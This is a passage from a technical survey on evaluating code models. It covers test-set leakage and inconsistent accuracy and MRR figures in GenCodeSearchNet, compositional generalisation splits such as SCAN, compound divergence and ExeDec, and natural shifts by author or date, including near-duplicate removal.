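
Some of CoSQA's functions may also be in the fine-tuning set, since both come from the Python part of CodeSearchNet. Lu and colleagues avoided overlap with the training functions in a smaller test with web queries by taking code only from the validation and test parts of the corpus. Diera and colleagues say only that CoSQA uses "the Python subset", and they report no check for shared functions. Of all the test sets, CoSQA has the code closest to the fine-tuning set by total variation distance, but that would be true of any Python code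 that kept its names, even without shared functions. Comparing the text of the functions in the two sets would show whether they overlap.

If there is an overlap, CoSQA still tests new descriptions, but partly on code that the model was trained on. A fine-tuned model could then identify the right function more easily, which would make the robustness score too high.

### Accuracies and rankings that don't fit together

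Fine-tuned CodeBERT has a matching accuracy of 96.07% on StatCodeSearch and an MRR of 0.0251, which is less than half of what random ordering would give. The paper does not check whether one model can produce both figures, but it describes the method in enough detail for readers to check this themselves.

Let $t$ be the share of fitting pairs that the model accepts and $f$ the share of non-fitting pairs that it wrongly accepts. The test has equal numbers of each, so

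$$\frac{t+(1-f)}{2}=0.9607.$$

The error rates on the two kinds of pair, $1-t$ and $f$, therefore add up to 0.0786. Ranking is worst when all the errors are on non-fitting pairs, which gives $t=1$ and $f=0.0786$. If some of the errors were on fitting pairs, the model would label fewer distractors as fitting, and the lowest possible MRR would be higher.

Now take one query with its correct code and 99 distractors, and let $K$ be the number of distractors that the model wrongly accepts. Ranking uses the same matching score as acceptance, so the correct code, which the model accepts, must come ahead of every distractor that it rejects. At worst it comes behind all $K$ of the others, at rank $1+K$, and the reciprocal rank is at least $1/(1+K)$. If errors on different distractors are independent, $K$ has a binomial distribution, and

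$$E\left[\frac{1}{1+K}\right]=\sum_{k=0}^{99}\frac{1}{k+1}\binom{99}{k}f^k(1-f)^{99-k}=\frac{1-(1-f)^{100}}{100f}\approx 0.127.$$

The sum simplifies because $\frac{1}{k+1}\binom{99}{k}=\frac{1}{100}\binom{100}{k+1}$, which turns it into a binomial sum for 100 trials with only the first term missing.

The errors are probably not independent. A vague description such as "Frequency plot" may seem to fit dozens of scripts, while a precise one fits only its own. But there is a lower limit that doesn't need independence. The function $1/(1+K)$ is convex, so by Jensen's inequality its average is at least its value at the average $K$:

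$$E\left[\frac{1}{1+K}\right]\geq\frac{1}{1+99f}=\frac{1}{1+99\times 0.0786}\approx 0.114.$$

The reported 0.0251 is less than a quarter of this. Chance variation in a sample of 1,070 pairs is too small to explain the gap. Even if the true value of $f$ were 0.095, two standard errors higher, the limit would still be 0.096.

GenCodeSearchNet reports 24 pairs of accuracy and MRR for three fine-tuned models on eight test sets. The same limit applies to each pair, and seven of the 24 MRRs fall below it: those for all three models on Go and CoSQA, and for CodeBERT on StatCodeSearch. The worst mismatch is RoBERTa's on Go, where an accuracy of 99.18% requires an MRR of at least 0.38, but the reported value is 0.0469.

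Something must therefore be wrong with these seven results, or the ranking runs must have differed from the description. For example, the ranking runs could have used different versions of the models than the matching runs did, or the ranking program could contain a mistake. The program can't simply have reversed the order everywhere, because CodeBERT's MRR of 0.419 on AdvTest is far above chance.

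The other 17 results are possible, though some look strange. A model with 90% accuracy may wrongly accept up to 20% of non-fitting pairs. With 99 distractors, about 20 wrong candidates can then rank above the right one, which puts the lower limit for the MRR at about 0.05, no better than chance. A model with high accuracy can therefore be nearly useless for search.

### Errors in the averages

The table where Diera and colleagues average their results into the three scores and the combined score has smaller problems. Four of its entries don't follow from the results for the individual test sets.

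| Entry | Reported | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, cross-language MRR | 0.0322 | 0.0806 |
| CodeBERT, cross-language accuracy | 0.9170 | 0.9332 |
| CodeT5+ fine-tuned, robustness MRR | 0.1156 | 0.1625 |
| CodeBERT, combined MRR | 0.1236 | 0.1156 |

The value 0.1156 is both the reported robustness score of CodeT5+ and the correct combined score of CodeBERT, so somebody may have copied it into the wrong cell. The first three errors also affect the combined scores of their models. After recalculation, RoBERTa has a combined MRR of 0.117 and CodeBERT 0.116, which reverses their order in the paper. The difference is trivial, and both figures include results that fail the check on accuracy and MRR. The zero-shot models' scores are all consistent with the individual results.

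Diera and colleagues presented a poster in June 2024 that repeats the first three wrong values, and the ACL Anthology lists no correction to their paper.

### Later evidence

Three of the same authors reused StatCodeSearch a year later in *Isotropy Matters* (Diera, Galke and Scherp, 2024), ranking all 1,070 pieces of code for every description instead of 100. Random ranking in a pool of that size would give an MRR of about 0.007. Without fine-tuning, CodeBERT scored 0.011, CodeT5+ 0.045, and Code Llama, a much larger model built mainly for generating code, 0.024.

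The paper's purpose was to test whitening, a correction that takes little compute and no further training of the model. A model's vectors often point in much the same direction, so unrelated pieces of code look alike. Whitening stretches and squeezes the space so that the vectors spread out more evenly. It raised Code Llama's MRR on StatCodeSearch from 0.024 to 0.361. The model evidently already had much of the information it needed to match R code with descriptions, but the original method used that information poorly. Low zero-shot scores in general can therefore understate what a model has learned. The comparison slightly favours whitening, however, because the correction was calculated from the test set's own code and comments (though not from which belonged together), and a real search tool would not have all its users' queries in advance.

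The 2024 CodeT5+ result is hard to reconcile with the one from 2023. If the correct code is at rank $R$ among all 1,070 candidates and 99 of the others are drawn at random as distractors, the expected reciprocal rank in the smaller pool is at most $1070/(100R)$. Averaged over all queries, the MRR in the full pool is therefore at least 100/1070 of the MRR with 99 distractors. The 2023 figure of 0.631 implies a full-pool MRR of at least 0.059, but the 2024 figure is 0.045. Both papers used the same published version of CodeT5+. The later one cut off texts at 256 tokens, but code in StatCodeSearch averages only 134, so this probably explains little of the difference.

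The two papers' results also suggest very different levels of difficulty for the test set. In the 2023 paper, zero-shot CodeT5+ fell moderately, from 0.820 on the five CodeSearchNet languages to 0.631 on StatCodeSearch. In the 2024 paper, it scored between 0.54 and 0.76 on CodeSearchNet's languages, with far more candidates than before, but only 0.045 on StatCodeSearch. Anyone comparing a new model with these baselines should rerun them first.

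*XSearch* (2026) provides better evidence that small fine-tuned encoders rank badly on unfamiliar data. It tested search models on CodeSearchNet and then on *CoSQA+* (2024), a successor to CoSQA in which a query can have several correct answers. Encoder-only models scored very well on CodeSearchNet, where one reached an MRR of 0.803 on Ruby, but close to zero on CoSQA+. A 7-billion-parameter model, built on a text generator and fine-tuned on CodeSearchNet, reached 0.24 on CoSQA+. The paper's own method, which matches individual concepts in the query to parts of the code, reached 0.33 without a larger model. The harm that fine-tuning on one corpus does to performance on others therefore varies, and it seems to depend on the training objective as well as model size.

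## Compositional splits and what they isolate

GenCodeSearchNet does not test compositional generalisation. This ability matters for code because most new programs combine familiar operations in new ways. Researchers can also test it under tighter control than other kinds of generalisation, since they can generate all the examples and decide which combinations to keep out of training.

### SCAN and its held-out commands

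*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a small artificial language of commands that a model must translate into actions. "Jump left" becomes LTURN JUMP, and "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. With 13 words and six actions, the grammar produces 20,910 commands, each with exactly one correct translation. Lake and Baroni trained small recurrent networks, a standard type of language model at the time, on some of the commands and tested them on the rest.

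On a random split, with 80% of the commands used for training, the best network got 99.8% of the test commands right. This split is a fairly easy test, though. A network trained on only 4% of the commands still reached about 93%, and even in a 2% sample, every test phrase without "and" or "after" also occurred in the training data, eight times on average.

A second split used the 16,990 commands that take up to 22 actions for training and the 3,920 longer ones for testing. The best accuracy fell to 20.8%. It rose to 60.2% when Lake and Baroni told the network how long each answer should be, so part of the problem was stopping at the right point. But this split also tests new combinations. "Jump around left twice" takes 16 actions, so it can appear in training only with commands of six actions or fewer. Joining it to a longer command makes a combination that is both new and longer than any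 in training, so the score doesn't separate errors caused by length from errors caused by the new combination.

In a third split, the training data contained "jump" only on its own, alongside all kinds of commands with the other verbs, and the test consisted of longer commands with "jump". *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), a review by Baroni, reports that recurrent networks reached 12.5% accuracy on this split. The training data gave the networks little evidence that "jump" is a verb like "walk", because the two words never appeared in similar places. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore used words that appeared in several combinations during training, and held back only particular arrangements such as "jump around right". The networks did considerably better on some of these splits, but still didn't learn the rules reliably.

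A high score can mislead too. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the SCAN task, so models had to recover the command from the actions. They found that models that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task.

### Five properties with separate tests

*Compositionality decomposed* (2019), an earlier paper by Hupkes and three colleagues, distinguishes five properties that "compositional" can refer to. A model may have one of them without the others.

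| Property | Question | Example with code |
|---|---|---|
| Systematicity | Can the model recombine known parts? | train on `sum(sorted(x))` and `max(set(x))`; test on `sum(set(x))` |
| Productivity | Can it handle longer combinations than it saw in training? | train on up to four operations; test on six |
| Substitutivity | Does its answer stay the same when an equivalent part replaces another? | replace `x * 2` with `x + x` |
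| Localism | Does it work out a part in the same way whatever surrounds it? | compare its answer for `max(sorted(x))` with its answer when it evaluates `sorted(x)` first |
| Overgeneralisation | Does it apply a rule to an exception? | `round(1.5)` is 2 and `round(3.5)` is 4; does it answer 3 for `round(2.5)`? |

The answer 3 is wrong because Python 3 rounds halves to the nearest even number. But a model that makes this mistake early in training and later corrects it has probably learned a rule, while a model that never makes it may have memorised each case.

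Researchers still use the list. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (2025) applied four of the tests to models that process a text part by part, and left out the localism test because those models have that property by construction.

### Compound divergence

Keysers, Schärli and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, proposed a way to measure how well a split isolates new combinations. They call the smallest parts of an example atoms and the ways of combining them compounds. A good split has nearly the same atoms in training and test, at nearly the same frequencies, but very different compounds. If the atoms differed too, a low score might only mean that the test contains unfamiliar parts.

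To compare the frequencies in the two sets, they use a measure called the Chernoff coefficient. If item $k$ has a share of $p_k$ in the training set and $q_k$ in the test set, the coefficient is

$$C_\alpha=\sum_k p_k^{\alpha}\,q_k^{1-\alpha}.$$

It is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions with no item in common. Atom divergence and compound divergence are then

$$D_A=1-C_{0.5}(\text{atoms}),\qquad D_C=1-C_{0.1}(\text{compounds}).$$

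The small $\alpha$ for compounds means that it matters much more whether a compound occurs in training at all than how often it does.

Suppose every program has two steps, each from group A or group B, and count each ordered pair of groups as one compound. The training programs are half AA and half BB, and the test programs are half AB and half BA. In each set, half the steps are from A and half are from B, so $D_A=0$. The two sets share no compounds, so $D_C=1$.

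Now let a tenth of the training programs mix the groups, which makes the shares 45% AA, 45% BB, 5% AB and 5% BA. $D_A$ is still 0, but

$$D_C=1-2\times 0.05^{0.1}\times 0.5^{0.9}\approx 0.21.$$

With $\alpha=0.5$ the result would be 0.68. By this measure, even a small number of mixed programs in the training data makes the test combinations mostly familiar.

The real calculation also covers larger compounds, with weights that prevent double counting. When Keysers and colleagues split SCAN by output length, compound divergence ($D_C$) was 0.437, but $D_A$ was 0.034, above their limit of 0.02. The length split therefore changes the mix of parts as well as the combinations. Searching for the split with the highest $D_C$ raised it to about 0.735 and kept $D_A$ within the limit. They also built 239,357 questions with matching database queries and split them in the same way. All three types of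 model they tested generalised poorly, and accuracy fell steeply as $D_C$ rose.

A data generator can record which rules produced each example. Code from GitHub has no such record, so the test suite's designers have to decide whether an atom is a library call, a node in the syntax tree or a whole line. The same split can have a different divergence for each choice.

### Five splits for programs

*Compositional Generalization and Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2022) adapted these ideas to program synthesis, where a model receives examples of inputs and outputs and has to write a program that fits them all. It used seven splits, which *ExeDec* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reduced to five. The problems come in two sets. RobustFill involves editing text, such as turning "TURING, Alan" into "Alan.Turing". DeepCoder involves lists of integers, and its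 splits work as follows.

| Split | Training programs | Test programs | Similar case in ordinary code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer programs | one to four lines | five lines | a script longer than any in training |
| Mixed concepts | only group A, or only group B | both groups | scripts with TensorFlow or NumPy, then scripts with both |
| Reversed order | A first, then B | B first, then A | a check on inputs, reused at the end to check results |
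| New operation | Scanl1 alone, and longer programs without it | longer programs with Scanl1 | a new function that the model has seen only in isolation |
| Extended operation | Scanl1 with subtraction or minimum | Scanl1 with addition, multiplication or maximum | a library function that gains an option other functions already have |

Scanl1 goes through a list and keeps a running result. With addition, it turns [5, −2, 1] into the running totals [5, 3, 4].

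The last split shows why the choice of atoms matters. "Scanl1 with addition" is an atom the model never saw if each whole line is an atom, but it is a new combination if operations and their arguments are separate atoms, since other operations use addition in training.

#### Training on A∘A and B∘B, testing on A∘B

In the mixed-concepts split for DeepCoder, group A contains simple list operations such as Take and Sort, plus Map. Group B contains Filter, Count, ZipWith and Scanl1, each of which applies a smaller function, such as addition, to a list. One test problem gives the list [5, −2, 1] and the number 2, and asks for [3, 5]. A short solution starts with an operation from group B and continues with two from group A:

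```
x2 = Scanl1 (+) x0    # [5, 3, 4]
x3 = Take x1 x2       # [5, 3]
x4 = Sort x3          # [3, 5]
```

A Transformer wrote the first line correctly but continued with Filter and ZipWith instead of Take and Sort, because no program in its training data switched between groups of operations. When Shi and colleagues gave it the result of the first line as input, so that only Take and Sort remained, it solved the problem. It could therefore use operations from each group, and failed only when it had to combine the groups in one program.

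The split needs another safeguard because different programs can solve the same problem. If a program that uses only group A also fits the examples, a correct answer doesn't show that the model can mix groups. For DeepCoder, Shi and colleagues enumerated all programs up to a maximum length and kept a test problem only if all its shortest solutions were of the test type, though a longer solution of the training type could still exist.

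### What ExeDec gained, and why

ExeDec writes programs one step at a time. One model predicts a subgoal, which is what the next step should produce, and a second model writes a single operation to produce it. ExeDec then runs that operation, computes what remains to be done and repeats. Shi and colleagues compared it with a version without subgoals and with a Transformer that writes the whole program at once. They trained all three from scratch and tested them on 1,000 problems per split.

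| Method | RobustFill, in-distribution | RobustFill, mean of five splits | DeepCoder, in-distribution | DeepCoder, mean of five splits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, whole program | 90.9% | 42.4% | 53.6% | 5.7% |
| Step by step, no subgoals | 94.9% | 80.2% | 64.7% | 18.1% |
| ExeDec | 95.5% | 87.0% | 61.2% | 23.1% |

On RobustFill, an in-distribution test would have shown a gap of less than five points between the Transformer and ExeDec, compared with 45 on the compositional splits. Most of the gain on these splits comes from working step by step, even without subgoals (37.8 of the 44.6 points on RobustFill and 12.4 of the 17.4 on DeepCoder).

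ExeDec beat the Transformer on every split, but the benefit of subgoals varied. Shi and colleagues measured how often a model gets the next step right when all the earlier ones are correct. For ExeDec, multiplying the subgoal model's accuracy by the operation model's accuracy given correct subgoals roughly estimates how often the two together get the step right. The estimate is probably a little low, because the operation model can sometimes recover from a wrong subgoal. The table shows these figures for RobustFill, and how many of 200 DeepCoder problems PaLM 2, a Google language model from 2023, solved with four worked examples in its prompt.

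| Split | Next step right, no subgoals | Next step right, ExeDec (estimate) | PaLM 2, whole program | PaLM 2, ExeDec-style prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer programs | 94.0% | 93.7% | 0 | 2 |
| Mixed concepts | 90.5% | 94.3% | 1 | 3 |
| Reversed order | 87.4% | 89.8% | 6 | 11 |
| New operation | 84.4% | 88.3% | 0 | 4 |
| Extended operation | 82.3% | 79.3% | 5 | 10 |

Small differences in accuracy per step compound over a program. With six steps, 94.3% accuracy per step gives a 70% chance of a correct program, while 90.5% gives 55%. Subgoals seem to help most with mixed concepts and new operations. PaLM 2 solved too few problems to say much about individual splits. Even when the test needed no new combinations, it solved only 23 problems, or 36 with the ExeDec-style prompt.

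Zenkner, Sesterhenn and Bartelt (2025), in *Shedding Light on Task Decomposition in Program Synthesis*, examined the source of ExeDec's gain. They removed its subgoal model and kept its operation-writing model, which had not been trained to break problems down and now targeted the final output directly at every step. On DeepCoder, this version did much worse than ExeDec on the split with longer programs but came close on average across the other splits, although ExeDec kept an advantage on mixed concepts. Zenkner and colleagues conclude that the gain comes mainly from calling the operation-writing model repeatedly and running its output each time. They tested only one decomposition method, and mostly on DeepCoder.

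One of ExeDec's solutions also exposes a weakness in the scoring. The task was to compute a running maximum, which takes one line with Scanl1. ExeDec instead sorted the list, then took the larger of the two numbers at each position in the original and sorted lists. This correctly turns [42, −48] into [42, 42], and it works for every list of two numbers. The problem's examples contained only lists of that length. For [3, 1, 2], however, it produces [3, 2, 3] instead of [3, 3, 3]. In the extended-operation split, such an answer would count as a success even though it doesn't use Scanl1 and is wrong for some longer lists. More varied examples would catch the error, and checking which operations the program uses would show whether it passed in the intended way.

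More recent models do better on some tests of this kind. In *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages*, Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues (2026) trained models on single operations and tested them on pairs, $f(g(x))$. Every method scored at least 0.95 in-distribution. On the pairs, a model that simply read the examples scored 0.13, while their method scored 0.91. Their method learns a small vocabulary of operations and, for each new problem, adjusts its program until it fits the examples. Without that adjustment, it scored only 0.17. In a related test, the method was trained only on list shifts of up to five places. It learned one token for a one-place shift and another for a two-place shift, then built an eight-place shift from four of the first and two of the second.

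### New sequences that compute old functions

All these splits assume that the held-out combinations are new to the model, which nobody can guarantee for a model pretrained on a huge corpus. Shi and colleagues addressed this by writing the PaLM 2 problems with an invented library, which could not have been in the pretraining data. The library gave new names and conventions to familiar operations, such as sorting a list or keeping the positive numbers.

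Familiar combinations can get into a test through equivalent programs as well as through pretraining. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues, 2026) shows that a new sequence of operations can compute a familiar function. For example, doubling every number in a list and then sorting it gives the same result as sorting first and then doubling, so a model trained on one order can answer correctly for the other without combining the operations.

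Pruthi and colleagues trained small Transformers on sequences of six string operations, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels. The models learned to give the final output without intermediate steps. The researchers then varied the share of test sequences that had an equivalent in training, while keeping the test set the same size.

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | Accuracy |
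|---|---|
| 0% | 0.4% |
| 20% | 6.2% |
| 50% | 10.0% |
| 60% | 22.0% |
| 70% | 44.9% |
| 100% | 78.2% |

"Equivalent" has a loose meaning here. Two sequences are linked if their outputs match on at least 1% of 1,000 random inputs, and sequences connected by a chain of links form a class. This puts all 720 possible orders of the six operations into only 14 classes, and the sequences in a class often end in similar ways. Removing a class from training therefore removes some endings too, which could explain part of the drop. But a strict threshold removes too little. When Pruthi and colleagues required matches on 95% of inputs, accuracy was 84% even with supposedly no classes shared between training and test, because many partial equivalents remained in training.

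A second experiment avoids the problem of endings. Its operations were random letter substitutions, which almost never produce two equivalent sequences. On random splits, the models learned the training sequences perfectly and scored zero on new ones. Adding an operation that does nothing created many exactly equivalent sequences, and accuracy on new sequences became nearly perfect.

The score of zero may overstate how badly these models combine substitutions, though, because they never saw what any single substitution does. Models that also trained on the intermediate outputs scored nearly 100% on new sequences of the same length. Their accuracy fell when operations appeared in different positions in training and test. The reversed-order split of Shi and colleagues also changes positions, since it moves every operation into the half of the program where it never occurred in training. A low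 score on that split may come from the new positions as much as from the new combinations.

Pruthi and colleagues also tested Llama3-8B, a pretrained model, on predicting what programs output. They used six implementations of each of nine functions from LiveCodeBench, a benchmark built from programming-contest problems. The fine-tuning data included four of the six implementations for none, five or all nine of the functions, and the total amount of data stayed constant. Accuracy rose substantially for functions with implementations in the fine-tuning data and only slightly for most of the others. Replacing the function names with random strings did not change this pattern, so the model wasn't just linking names to outputs.

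The experiment is less controlled than the ones with string operations because the implementations differ in length and in the libraries they use. Pruthi and colleagues don't claim that equivalence explains the whole gain. They also assume that Llama3-8B had not been trained to predict outputs, citing its performance before fine-tuning, but it could still have been trained on solutions to the same contest problems.

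They recommend that benchmarks count a test combination as unseen only if no training combination computes the same function. For short programs, this is fairly easy to check by running the training and test combinations on many inputs and comparing the outputs, although this can't prove that two programs agree on the inputs that weren't tested.

### Estimating compositionality without a split

*Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs* (Xu, Wang and Wang, 2026) proposes estimating compositionality without held-out combinations. The model sees all the examples and must write a program that reproduces them. If it has recognised the parts, it can write a short program with one rule for each part; otherwise it can only list the examples.

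In their task, a string of four letters determines a 4×4 grid of dots and stars. Each letter has two possible values and controls four cells, so there are 16 strings. A program that lists them all needs 16 entries with four letters and 16 cells each, for a size of 320. A program that treats the letters separately needs only eight entries, with one letter and four cells each, for a size of 40. Xu and colleagues add 20 to the size for every grid that the program gets wrong and convert the total $L$ into a score from 0 to 100:

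$$C=100\times\frac{320-L}{320-40}.$$

Totals below 40 count as 40, and totals above 320 count as 320. A program of size 40 with two wrong grids has $L=80$ and scores about 86.

The scores depended heavily on the layout. OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 95.7 when each letter controlled a row, but its average fell to 27.3 for columns and 0.7 for randomly chosen cells. The best score of any model on random cells was 10. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the figures don't describe current ones. The four models that Xu and colleagues checked wrote correct programs at least 98% of the time when given the rules in words, so a lack of programming skill did not cause their low scores.

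This method avoids the question of which combinations are new, but it measures a different ability. Qwen-Max correctly completed every unseen grid in the row layout after seeing eight examples, yet its programs scored only 46.7. Across models, the two measures were not significantly correlated. The method also relies on hand-written rules to turn a program into a table of entries, and these rules would be hard to extend to ordinary software. It can't replace a split for code search, where the model ranks candidates and has no rule to write down.

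### Applying this to a code search suite

The designer of a compositional test for code search has to state which property it measures and change only that property between fine-tuning and testing. A test of systematicity, for example, could use fine-tuning functions that either read files or sort, and test functions that do both. The candidates for each query must include functions that do only one of the two, because otherwise a model that recognises file reading and ignores sorting can still rank the right function first.

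The suite also needs evidence that the model learned each part, which takes two further tests on held-out functions that only read files or only sort. Suppose that a model finds the right function for 90% of the queries in each. If the combined test requires both skills and errors are independent, the expected score is

$$0.9\times 0.9=0.81.$$

A score of 80% on the combined test would then not suggest a problem with combinations, but a score of 50% would. A small gap between familiar and new combinations isn't enough to show that a model combines things well, since a model that scores 20% on both has no gap but has learned very little. *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* therefore multiplies its measure of the gap by the training accuracy.

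The most direct control is a second model, fine-tuned on the same number of functions, some of which both read files and sort. The two training sets should have the same proportions of reading and sorting and the same typical function length. If the second model does much better on the combined test, the missing combinations are the likely cause. If both do badly, the test functions may be harder. For a pretrained model, this comparison shows what the combinations add during fine-tuning, but it can't rule out that the first model saw them during pretraining.

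## Naturally occurring shifts in place of constructed splits

A compositional split lets the experimenter decide exactly what is new in the test. The experimenter can instead use a difference that arose naturally, for example by testing on code written by other programmers or in a later year. They still choose which programmers or dates to hold out, but they don't control how the held-out code differs from the rest.

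### Arguments for natural shifts, and replies

The main argument for using natural shifts is that they resemble the changes that occur when a model is in use. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Robustness to synthetic changes, such as added noise or simulated fog, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural ones, such as newly collected photographs. However, *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) reports that carefully selected sets of corruptions predict natural robustness better than the usual sets. Both results concern images and may not hold for code.

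Natural shifts are realistic, but they change several properties at once. Code from a later year may use newer libraries, come from other programmers, solve different problems or be harder. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten natural shifts, gives the example of a model trained to find heads of wheat in European photographs and tested on North American ones. If wheat grows more densely in the test regions, even a model trained there would score lower, so the drop in score would overstate the effect of the shift.

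Natural shifts are also available at scale, because version histories record an author and a date for every change, and splitting by either needs no new annotation. But researchers can't control the size of a natural shift, and many barely reduce performance. Koh and colleagues picked data sets with large drops and left out several real-world shifts that had little effect, so their benchmark shows that natural shifts can reduce performance but not how often they do. In one of its data sets, accuracy at predicting class and method names in Python fell from 75.4% to 67.9% on unfamiliar repositories.

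A third argument is that nobody has tuned a natural shift to defeat a particular model. Taori and colleagues included ImageNet-A, a test set that contains only real photographs that a standard classifier, ResNet-50, got wrong. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored near chance on it, while accuracy rose steeply among stronger models, so the test exaggerates differences between models whose performance is close to ResNet-50's. A split by date avoids this bias unless someone then filters the data with a model, as CoSQA's developers did with their search queries.

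The drawback of using a naturally occurring shift is that it doesn't test a specific hypothesis about why a model might fail. If a model's score drops when only the names in the code are replaced with neutral ones, the names are the cause. But a lower score on code from 2026 could be due to anything that has changed since the training data was collected.

Constructed splits are not always a harsher test than naturally occurring shifts. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, compared several kinds of split with new samples on seven language tasks. Random splits overestimated performance on the new samples in all seven tasks. Splits that came close to maximising the difference between training and test data still overestimated it in four, although their mean squared error was less than half that of random splits.

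*The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability* (2024), which studied dividing words into meaningful parts in 19 languages, complicates this result. When the new samples were random, difference-maximising splits predicted scores much worse than random splits did, because they were too pessimistic. Difference-maximising splits predicted better only when the new samples were themselves unusual, with an average error of 0.09 compared with 0.15 for random splits. The better choice of split therefore depends on how much the new data differ from the old.

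### Building a split by author or date

The first step is to record each example's author, date and hosting platform. The date should be the example's own, not the repository's creation date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that a repository can be years older than the bug report that becomes a test task. Labels also need dates. If a programmer discovered in 2026 that a change from 2024 was faulty, a model meant to represent knowledge in 2025 has to train on that change as "not faulty".

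The next step is to choose a boundary that matches the intended use. A team might use a model to document an old codebase all at once, or to suggest a comment each time a programmer finishes a function. In the second case, the model can only have trained on earlier code. *Impact of Evaluation Methodologies on Code Summarization* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 18 papers on writing comments and naming functions, and found none that had tested models this way. Fifteen had shuffled functions from all projects together.

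To see whether this mattered, Nie and colleagues collected timestamped Java code from GitHub. For the time-based split, they trained on code from before 2019, validated on code from 2019 and tested on code from 2020. They cut every training set to 50,879 examples and compared each pair of splits on the test functions they shared, so differences in score came from the training data. A Transformer that wrote comments scored 65.6 BLEU after training on the shuffled data and 56.3 after training only on earlier code.

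The choice of boundary can change which model is best. Nie and colleagues tested models on naming functions and scored the words in each predicted name by F1, which combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of correct words that the model found. After training on earlier code from all projects, including those in the test, Code2Vec scored 53.9 and Code2Seq 40.6. After training only on other projects, Code2Vec scored 13.0 and Code2Seq 28.8 on the same functions. Code2Vec can only return names from its training data, which works well as long as a project reuses its old names, while Code2Seq assembles names from smaller pieces.

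A single cut-off date can also give an unrepresentative result. *Mismeasuring the Life of a Line of Code* (2026) describes a model that predicts how soon programmers will remove a line. It was scored by concordance, which is roughly the share of pairs of lines put in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. The score ranged from 0.55 to 0.72 over five cut-off dates, depending on which projects happened to be deleting code. Trying several dates shows how much the result depends on the choice. *InteractBench* (2026) tried several cut-off years for contest problems with six recent models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and found that scores changed gradually as the year moved.

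Examples that share an origin must stay on the same side of the split. In the study of removed lines, concordance was 0.83 when the data was split by file, but about 0.75 when all lines that a programmer had added in the same commit (a saved set of changes) were kept together. Lines from the same commit often have the same outcome, and a commit can touch many files, so a split by file can leak part of the answer into the training data. The result for the commit split was close to the 0.72 that the model reached when it predicted forward in time. A split by author must keep together everything a person wrote, under all their accounts.

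### Near-duplicates across the boundary

Keeping groups whole doesn't stop copied code from appearing in both the training and test data, because programmers take code from other people's projects and from their own older ones. Allamanis (2018), in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code*, measured how common this is in ten collections of code. In one large Java collection, 24.1% of the test files would have a near-duplicate in the training data after a random split by file. After a split by project, the figure was still 8.9%.

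To measure how duplicate files affect scores, Allamanis trained a small language model on JavaScript files without removing duplicates. He then tested it with and without the test files that had near-duplicates in the training set. Accuracy at predicting the next token was 55.1% with them and 49.1% without. For identifiers (names chosen by programmers), accuracy fell from 17.7% to 8.6%. Larger versions of the model gained more from duplicates, so a comparison on uncleaned data favours models that are good at memorising.

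Allamanis's detector compares the identifiers and literal values (such as numbers and strings) in two files. For two sets $A$ and $B$, the Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Two files count as near-duplicates if their Jaccard similarity is above 0.8 when each distinct item counts once, and above 0.7 when repeated items count each time they occur. If two files have 40 distinct items each and share 37, the first similarity is 37/43, or 0.86, which is above the threshold. If they share only 35, it is 35/45, or 0.78, and the detector does not flag them, so renaming five variables can hide a copy. The detector also skips files with fewer than 20 identifiers, so a suite made of short functions would need a lower minimum.

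*Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) examined cases where a model reproduced what a training function does without reproducing its text. In the training data of the open model OLMo-3, these functions had an average of 83 semantic near-duplicates but fewer than one textual near-duplicate. The study concludes that removing textual duplicates isn't enough.

A "deduplicated" data set can still contain near-duplicates. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) applied Allamanis's thresholds to SecretBench, a collection of code for training models to spot exposed passwords and keys, and reduced it from 97,479 samples to 36,793. That total is the sum of 21,484 unique samples, one representative for each of 6,837 groups of exact copies, and all 8,472 samples classed as near-duplicates, so the cleaning removed only surplus exact copies.

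Whether a test should include duplicated code depends on how the tool will be used. Programmers paste copied code instead of typing it, so a completion tool cannot help with it, and Allamanis recommends excluding it from the test. A tool that restores names in obfuscated programs will often be run on copied libraries, so its test should include them. When duplicates should be excluded, removing them from the test set, as Nie and colleagues did, leaves the training data unchanged.

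### Two controls

A random split of the same data, with training and test sets the same size as those in the shifted split, shows how the model scores without a shift. Repeating the random split a few times shows how much scores vary by chance.

A random split can't show whether the code beyond the boundary is harder in itself. As with a compositional split, that takes a second model, which Koh and colleagues recommend training on an equally large mixture of data from both sides and testing on the same examples. Let $A(T,E)$ be the accuracy after training on $T$ and testing on $E$. For a split by date, the usual gap then divides into two parts:

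$$A(\text{old},\text{old})-A(\text{old},\text{new})=\big[A(\text{old},\text{old})-A(\text{mixed},\text{new})\big]+\big[A(\text{mixed},\text{new})-A(\text{old},\text{new})\big].$$

If a model trained on old code scores 90% on old code and 80% on new code, and training on a mix of both raises the score on new code to 86%, then 6 points of the 10-point gap come from the lack of suitable training data and 4 remain even with it. The mixed training set must contain none of the test examples. The 6 points may be a slight underestimate because the mixed model has to fit both kinds of code.

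### CodeS: natural and constructed shifts side by side

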